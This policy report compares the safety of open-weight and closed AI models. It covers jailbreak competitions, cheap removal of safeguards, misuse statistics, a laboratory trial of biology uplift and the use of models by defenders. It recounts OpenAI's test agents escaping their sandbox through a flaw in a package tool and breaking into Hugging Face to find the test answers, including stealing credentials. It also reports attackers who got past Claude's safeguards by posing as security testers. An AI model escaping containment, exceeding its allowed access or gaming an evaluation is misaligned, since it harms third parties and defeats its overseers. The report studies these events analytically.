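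The comparison of OpenAI's open gpt-oss with its closed GPT-5.2 is the clearest evidence that a company's open model can be less safe than its closed one, but the two models differ in more than their openness. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, four months after gpt-oss, which was less capable than OpenAI's best closed models even when it was released.

The hijacking competition's results for closed models suggest how much age and size can matter when openness stays the same. The rerun attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Among Anthropic's models, the attack success rate rose from 0.5% for Opus, the most capable, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku.

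A better test would compare an open and a closed model of similar age and ability from one company, with the closed model tested both with and without its filters. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time against the open model, 10% against the closed model with its filters on, and 25% with them off. Filters then account for 15 of the 20 percentage points between the two models, and only the other 5 could come from differences in how the company trained them. Outsiders usually can't run this test, because only the developer can switch off its filters.

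### What developers publish before release

Tests of a few models can miss how careful a company is overall. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, graded the safety practices of nine companies in six areas for its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta, which has released both open and closed models, came fourth, ahead of the Chinese open-weight developers Alibaba and Z.ai. The three companies that failed were DeepSeek, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

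Developers of closed models took the top three places, but xAI did not get a good grade, even though it sells access to its models and published a safety framework in August 2025, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The grades cover governance and transparency as well as technical work, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

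Some leading open-weight developers publish little about safety when they release a model. Z.ai reported strong coding results for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, no results for safeguards or hijacking. NVIDIA's model card for Kimi K3 lists the training and testing data as undisclosed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety in the technical reports that Chang and colleagues read, whereas Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely.

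In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored higher on transparency, on average, than the eight closed ones in every category. Google and OpenAI got no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size. But three of the open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half, so a company that publishes its weights may still disclose little else.

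Money may explain part of this. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which leaves less for safety testing than the largest American companies can afford. That is also far below California's $500 million threshold, so SB 53 would not require Z.ai to publish a safety framework in 2026, however large its models. If Z.ai's revenue kept doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it would pass the threshold in 2028, at about $840 million. CAISI thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so revenue is an unreliable sign of which open models deserve the most attention.

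### The record of the large closed developers

Safety laws focus on large developers because their models are the most capable, but the evidence on whether these developers are careful is mixed. According to Axios, the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Closed models also fail after release in ways that a refusal rate doesn't measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41% of the risky tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check. On a smaller set of tasks, it correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests, but only 20.8% after the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment. In 12 cases, a filter stopped GPT-5.6 Terra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 only after the agent had left a working demonstration or exploit in its workspace, and these cases still counted as refusals.

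Tests of released models also miss anything that goes wrong inside a company before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation in July 2026. Outsiders can study that case because both companies published technical accounts and the non-profit METR investigated it. Ranking companies by their known incidents would be misleading, because a company that doesn't disclose a failure would look safer than one that does. This is partly why reporting duties such as those in SB 53 matter.

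### Does openness itself make the difference?

A company's decision to publish a model's weights may be related to how safe the model is. A developer that thinks a model is dangerous has good reason to keep the weights private, which would make published models look safer than average. But a developer with little money for safety work may publish its weights to attract users, which would make published models look less safe. A simple comparison of average safety between open and closed models mixes these effects with the effect of openness itself.

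Open release could also change how a company prepares a model. Meta told developers that they were "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", leaving part of the work to them. Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms. A company that runs its own service cannot pass on that work as easily. But a developer that knows it cannot withdraw a model might test it more thoroughly first. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, recommends more cautious thresholds for open releases for this reason. The tests so far suggest that open developers have commonly left safeguards to others, but the tests can't show how often the same companies would have done better with a closed model.

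The framework also distinguishes misuse from loss of human control over a model, and it leaves out the latter because its authors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion, but the tests described here do not contradict it, since they measure whether models obey the wrong people, not whether they pursue their own aims.

Critics of safety laws mainly claim that outside scrutiny makes models safer over time, which a test on release day can't measure. Comparing how quickly successive open and closed models improve would be better evidence. In the few available examples, DeepSeek's V3.1 was less secure than the earlier R1-0528, while Google made a large improvement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without publishing the weights of either.

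Closed models can benefit from outside scrutiny too. The hijacking competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and hundreds of people found faults in closed models just by sending them inputs. The organisers gave AI companies the successful attacks on their own models so they could fix the faults. The organisers released much less to the public, including 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Other researchers can use these to study an open model's weaknesses, but they must ask the organisers to run tests with the full set.

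The comparison with open-source software is even harder to test, because few models come with their training data. OLMo does, but Saebo, Dziemian, Chang and their colleagues did not test it. Their results therefore apply to models people can download but not fully inspect.

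## How much misuse do open weights enable?

People have used open weights to make thousands of models without safeguards, and altered open models are the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. There is much less evidence that open weights have led to serious cyberattacks, and no publicly known biological attack has involved them. This record is incomplete because nobody can monitor private copies of a model. The best experiments on biological weapons also tested models that are now more than a year old.

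### What a developer gives up

A company that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over safeguards, monitoring and recall. Casper and colleagues explain that people can undo any open model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so developers can at best make this harder.

Developers also cannot monitor private copies of open models. If a customer repeatedly asks a closed model for malware, the company can close the account or call the police. If the same person runs a downloaded model at home, the developer cannot see the requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this "unmonitorable misuse" as one reason for countries to work together on open-weight models. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers, but someone who wants to avoid monitoring can run a private copy instead.

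A licence that forbids misuse does little good if the developer never learns of a breach or cannot reach the person responsible. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Nobody can recall published weights. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider this a significant barrier to casual users. More determined people can find a copy elsewhere. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that others had repackaged each altered model an average of 2.4 times, often in a smaller format that runs on a home computer. One account that later disappeared from Hugging Face had shared 936 of these copies, only about 11% of the 8,164 counted.

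A closed developer's control is incomplete because someone could steal the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

### How easily people remove safeguards

In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power, as Toh and Jain recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Until late 2025, according to 10a Labs, this kind of work required some knowledge of how a model works internally, but free software now does most of it.

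In May 2026 the *Financial Times* used a tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests the newspaper worked on with Alice, an AI safety group, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code to steal credit-card details. The tool's creator claimed that he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its models carefully before launch, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

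These tests show that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers were correct or would have helped someone who already had a search engine.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it less capable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of the company's open-weight gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its ability to answer difficult science questions.

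Some closed models can be altered too. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But because the developer runs the service, it can inspect the training examples, reject the job or delete the altered model later. An attacker may still disguise the examples well enough to pass inspection, but risks losing the model and the account.

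### How many altered models there are

10a Labs found 3,471 original models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 with their safeguards deliberately removed. About 89 appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, after the new software came out. The software's creator gives a similar total, more than 3,500 models with 13 million downloads, but he counts only models made with his software, and nobody has verified his figures.

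An earlier count was much higher. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads but never had safeguards to remove. The count is therefore a better measure of how many unprotected models are available than of how often people remove safeguards from protected ones.

Counts of downloads and models don't measure crime, because people also use unrestricted models to write adult fiction, test their own company's security or avoid refusals they find annoying. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects built on these models on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses. Most of the projects seem obscure.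 They had an average of seven "stars", which users give to projects they like, or about 11,600 in total.

Safety laws aimed at the largest models would miss much of this activity. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' collection had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the threshold in the American state laws. Small models are also less likely to provide expert help with weapons, which those laws are meant to prevent.

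### Marginal risk

The number of altered models doesn't show how much harm they add, because some of the people who misuse them would have done the same damage with other tools. Researchers call the added harm marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose fraudsters in one country steal $100 million a year. A company releases a model, fraudsters start using it in half of their scams, and the total rises to $104 million. The model's marginal risk is the additional $4 million a year, even though fraudsters used it in about $50 million of fraud.

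The answer also depends on what would have happened if the company had not published the weights. If it had sold access to the same model and kept the weights private, fraudsters might have stolen $103 million. Publishing the weights would then account for $1 million of the $4 million increase, and the existence of the model would account for the rest. A debate about open weights should focus on the $1 million, but most studies compare people who have a model with people who have none.

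Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a framework in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It asks anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to do six things:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Provide evidence of what open models add.
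5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the main assumptions and uncertainties.

Phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, are one example. Criminals sent them long before language models existed, and spam filters and browser warnings can stop many of them no matter who wrote the text. A study that shows only that an open model can write a convincing phishing email covers the first step and part of the fourth. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse left out several steps, and concluded that the research of the time could not establish the marginal risk of open models in most areas.

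The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, similarly concluded that year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew, as Toh and Jain note. The NTIA was judging the models of 2024, so its finding is a weak guide to what the government should do about much more capable ones, though its advice to keep collecting evidence is more useful now.

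### When small increases add up

Marginal risk can make a series of releases look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies each publish a model, and each model raises expected harm by 5% over the level just before it. Each company can honestly say that its own release made little difference. Yet the total has risen by 63%:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection, and so do Wallace and colleagues, although their employer used marginal risk to help justify releasing gpt-oss. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

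The 63% figure depends on every model adding something new and on defences not improving. If the second model offers only the help that the first already gave, it adds nothing, and the total rises by less. But this objection also reveals a problem with incentives, because a company can cite a rival's open model as proof that its own release changes little, and the next company can then cite both. Comparing each new model with the situation on a fixed date, as well as with the latest rival, would show the accumulated increase.

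### Sexual images of real people and children

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for sexual imagery. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In a 2025 study, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt at the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to generate images of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Many, but not all, were intended for making sexual images without the person's consent.

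Download counts don't measure how many images people made, since one person might never use a downloaded model while another makes thousands of pictures with it. But misuse leads to harm much more directly here than it does with weapons. A person who generates a sexual image of a classmate has already made the harmful thing, while someone who asks a model for a bomb design still has to build the bomb.

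The marginal risk is probably substantial as well. Before image generators, faking such images with photo-editing software took skill and time. A company that runs an image generator can block requests for them and report users to the police. Some companies do this badly, so closed services cause harm too. Someone with a private copy of an open model avoids these checks altogether.

California's SB 53 and similar state laws do not address this problem, because it is outside their definition of catastrophic risk and popular open image models took far less computing power to train than the laws' threshold. Supporters of those laws therefore can't use the best-documented misuse of open weights as evidence for them. That misuse better supports laws against making and sharing the images, and duties on the websites that host the models.

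### Cyberattacks

Few confirmed cyberattacks have used an open-weight model. In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, described one in which attackers emailed malware to officials. The malware used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The commands were fairly routine and a programmer could have written them in advance, so the model probably added little. The malware also relied on a copy of Qwen running on Hugging Face's service, so a company could have cut off its access.

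Criminals are clearly interested in uncensored open models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about them on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial hacking chatbots. The listings don't show how many people succeeded in using the models for crime, or what they would have done without them.

The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state (which it called GTG-1002) had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be doing legitimate security tests. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

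This case supports both sides. It shows that serious misuse can happen even when weights are private, and a state with access to open Chinese models still chose a closed American one, perhaps because it was better. But Anthropic could see the attack and stop it. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the victims might have found the break-ins without learning that AI was involved.

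The number of confirmed cases is a poor way to compare misuse of open and closed models. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, but they attribute it to analyses by AI companies, which mostly see what happens on their own services. To find most uses of an open model, investigators would need to examine attackers' computers or malware. The few known cases are therefore compatible with either little misuse of open models or a good deal of it.

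### A laboratory trial with novices

For biological weapons, there is no documented harm from misuse, so the evidence comes from experiments. These mostly measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is not dangerous and that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The people who judged the results didn't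 know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, rate the researchers planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
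| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four participants with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The models helped most with growing cells, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were less useful for assembling DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

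The trial doesn't prove that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times. A greater share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. This later analysis was not part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit.

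A real attacker would face other obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials or join the separate tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. More experienced users might have got more help from the same models.

All the models in the trial were closed, but the companies' safety classifiers were off. The results therefore show roughly how much an equally capable open model would have helped, since its users could also run it without classifiers. They don't measure the marginal risk of publishing one more model. That would require comparing people who have the new model with people who have the open models already available.

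### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues made that kind of comparison before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually tested whether an open model, as released, refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it can do once somebody has altered it. OpenAI's researchers instead altered the model as an attacker might, training private versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

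The study of gpt-oss misuse assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The average criminal is far less capable. If even such an attacker could not make gpt-oss dangerous, less skilled people probably couldn't either.

The researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They also used OpenAI's risk scale, on which a model reaches "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level.

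In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, and on that one it scored a single point higher. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model that could also search the web. It was generally the most capable open model tested, but usually by a small margin. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

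Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. Every version scored at or below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The version trained for hacking often failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. This is weaker evidence than an independent review, because OpenAI was judging its own tests and wanted to release the model. It did publish the unfavourable comparisons along with the favourable ones.

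The estimate could be too high or too low. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. With it, those models could probably have scored higher, and if so, gpt-oss added even less than the results suggest. But the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a skilled attacker might have drawn more harmful capability from gpt-oss than they did.

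The Singapore Consensus now recommends that worst-case assessments of open models include malicious fine-tuning. That makes sense because nobody can undo the release of an open model, but few developers have OpenAI's staff and computing power. A small company or university might need outside help to do such a test well.

### What newer models change

The gpt-oss results and the trial with novices both date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. If open models trail closed ones by a year or less, some of today's open models may well have abilities comparable to ChatGPT Agent's.

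The change is already visible in hacking. Every model in OpenAI's test failed to attack a simulated network without hints. About a year later, Kimi K3 managed such an attack once in the British and American government assessment. The two tests were different, but it is no longer safe to assume that open models can't carry out these attacks.

Newer studies suggest that AI helps novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review also describes an AI system that can control a robot and grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Such systems could eventually remove some of the practical difficulties that stopped most participants in the trial,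 though an attacker would need access to one.

Reflection, an open-weight developer, has since tried to measure marginal risk directly. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. In the trial, which involved no laboratory work, novices used one of the two models to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and the company scored the plans against 14 requirements.

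Reflection tested what Beam would add to an existing open model, which is the right comparison for a release decision. But the results were not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the others. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion because it could easily have missed a real effect. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, which would provide better evidence if enough people take part.

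## Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

Open weights clearly help some defenders against cyberattacks, because a company under attack may need to analyse material that closed models refuse to handle. Whether they help defenders more than attackers depends mostly on how fast people can fix the weaknesses that a model exposes. A large software company can often fix them in days or weeks, while a clinic with old equipment, or a country facing a new virus, may need years. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, which gives defenders some warning. Defenders can make full use of that time only if they can use the best closed models or get fixes from someone who can.

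Supporters of open weights say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and need to be able to run them without a vendor's permission. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that attackers' AI agents "obviously don't respect any guardrails" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His main example is an attack on his own company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

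In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it normally applies for customers. The models could reach the outside world only through a tool for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that tool, used it to get onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

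Hugging Face runs code to process the datasets that people upload. The agents used a malicious dataset to run their own commands on the company's servers, then stole credentials and used them to get further into its network. Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to relate to the test.

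Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. To reconstruct the attack, staff first sent the logs to leading closed models through the developers' paid interfaces. The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, so the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The disclosure does not name the developers.

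Hugging Face staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. They used it to establish the order of events, list the credentials that the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company. When OpenAI called on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

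This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence, but weaker evidence that defenders need a model as capable as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, although it did much worse than the leading American models in a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 11 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

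The case also provides little evidence about what open weights give attackers, because the attacking models were closed. And Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, is the only source for how much time it saved.

Later accounts have made GLM-5.2's role sound larger. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says Hugging Face used it to "contain the intrusion", but Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis and lists ordinary repairs such as closing the flaw, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar lessons, such as isolating any system that runs outside code, but it also warns companies not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material.

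Hugging Face itself writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. Few small organisations own enough hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2. The rest could rent a hosted copy, but they would then have to send their logs outside the organisation.

### Would trusted access have been enough?

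Closed developers can also address this problem by checking who a defender is and then relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI already had a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before the attack, and it covered malware analysis. But OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack. If Hugging Face had enrolled earlier, an OpenAI model could probably have analysed the logs.

Applying during an attack is harder. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its own programme within two business days. On that schedule, a company that applied on Saturday 11 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's network, might have heard back on Tuesday, a day after the attack ended.

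Anthropic's programme covers incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. But Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and says approved users may still find legitimate work blocked. It says its filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", to make sure harmful ones don't get through. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

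Governments can also cut off access to a model that a company hosts, but nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The Record reports that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad.

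If Hugging Face had enrolled in advance, trusted access would therefore have met its need for analysis, but not its wish to keep the data in-house. An open model is a sensible backup even for a company with trusted access. But GLM-5.2 is already public, and a rule about future models would not change that. So the case for publishing more capable models has to rest on tasks that existing open models can't do.

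### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and its partners used the Hugging Face case to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. The alliance develops and shares open tools for defending software and AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive counted 37 founding companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. Membership had passed 120 by 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance's governance in September, as THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports.

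OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the founders of the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. But Techzine reports that all three support Akrites, a related Linux Foundation project that coordinates fixes for open-source software. So closed developers can support open defensive software without publishing their models.

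Much of what the alliance's members have contributed is software used around a model, such as identity checks for agents and tools that test a model for jailbreaks. Defenders can use many of these tools with closed models too. Some members have contributed or adapted small models for specific jobs. CrowdStrike, for example, is fine-tuning one of Nvidia's small open models to write the searches that analysts run on security logs, and reports 96% accuracy in its own tests. CrowdStrike benefits from open weights here because it can adapt the model to its own product. But people who want limits on open release are not worried about small models that write log searches.

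The alliance asks policymakers to avoid "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems". The safety laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU contain no such restriction. The alliance also wants defenders to know more about attacks. Its proposed SAFE guidelines would have companies report AI incidents and near misses confidentially, so that others can learn which protections failed.

### Why the balance differs by field

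In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for the same flaw. If the defender finds it first, a programmer can write a patch, and many programs install patches automatically. In his reply to the July letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that biology may be very different. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

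The laboratory evidence so far does not show that AI lets novices make viruses, but Amodei's point about speed does not depend on how capable today's models are. If a model can design both a virus and a vaccine, the attacker needs to make only a small amount of the virus, while the defenders have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people.

Cybersecurity has a milder version of the same problem, because some organisations patch much faster than others. British and American government tests of Kimi K3 suggest that the weakest defenders are the most exposed. K3 never took full control of Chrome, which Google maintains closely, but the testers concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network used in the tests had no staff defending it, so a well-run company would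 be harder to attack.

Publishing a capable model could make large companies safer but small ones less safe. For example, a clinic might have a scanner that runs on an operating system the manufacturer no longer updates. An open model might help the clinic find a flaw, but the clinic couldn't fix it without replacing the scanner. Patches can even increase the risk for organisations that don't install them, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

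### How far behind are open models?

Closed models usually reach a dangerous level of ability first, so defenders have some time before anyone can download an equally capable model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Both estimates use an index that combines many tests into one score.

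On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. These scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's plausible range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the 158 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured hacking ability directly, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the main network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

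AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance. The tests cover only hacking, so they don't measure how far open models trail in biology.

Open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices help small defenders, but they also help a criminal who wants to try thousands of targets and needs to break into only a few.

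Other estimates of the lag vary with the test used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on a general index. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, its four-month lag would really be nearly eight months.

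Defenders need to know how long it will take an open model to match today's best closed one, but all these estimates give the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its results can't predict when open models will repeat them. Kimi K3 came out three months later and averaged only 17 of the 32 network steps, so the wait may be longer than four months. It could also be much shorter, because a leading company can publish its weights at any time. Nvidia says SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, plans to publish the weights of its models.

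### What defenders can do in that time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the most capable closed models. They can search their own software for flaws and fix them before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. Whether the time is long enough depends on the defence:

time exposed = time needed to put the defence in place − warning period

If the result is negative, the defence is ready in time. The table shows this calculation for four invented cases, assuming work starts on the day the closed model appears.

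| Defence | Time needed | Exposed after a 4-month warning | Exposed after a 7-month warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates automatically | 2 weeks | None | None |
| Small firm that patches twice a year | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Vaccine for a new virus | 2 years | 20 months | 17 months |
| Clinic that must replace old equipment | 3 years | 32 months | 29 months |

The difference between four and seven months matters to the small firm but hardly to the clinic. The vaccine figures are optimistic, since scientists can't start developing a vaccine until they know which virus they face.

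Many small organisations will never use any model to search their own software for flaws. They depend on their suppliers, so giving suppliers early access to closed models may protect more of them than publishing weights would. The June export order showed a weakness in this plan when it kept Mythos 5 from defenders for at least ten days, or about a twelfth of a four-month warning.

### The case for waiting

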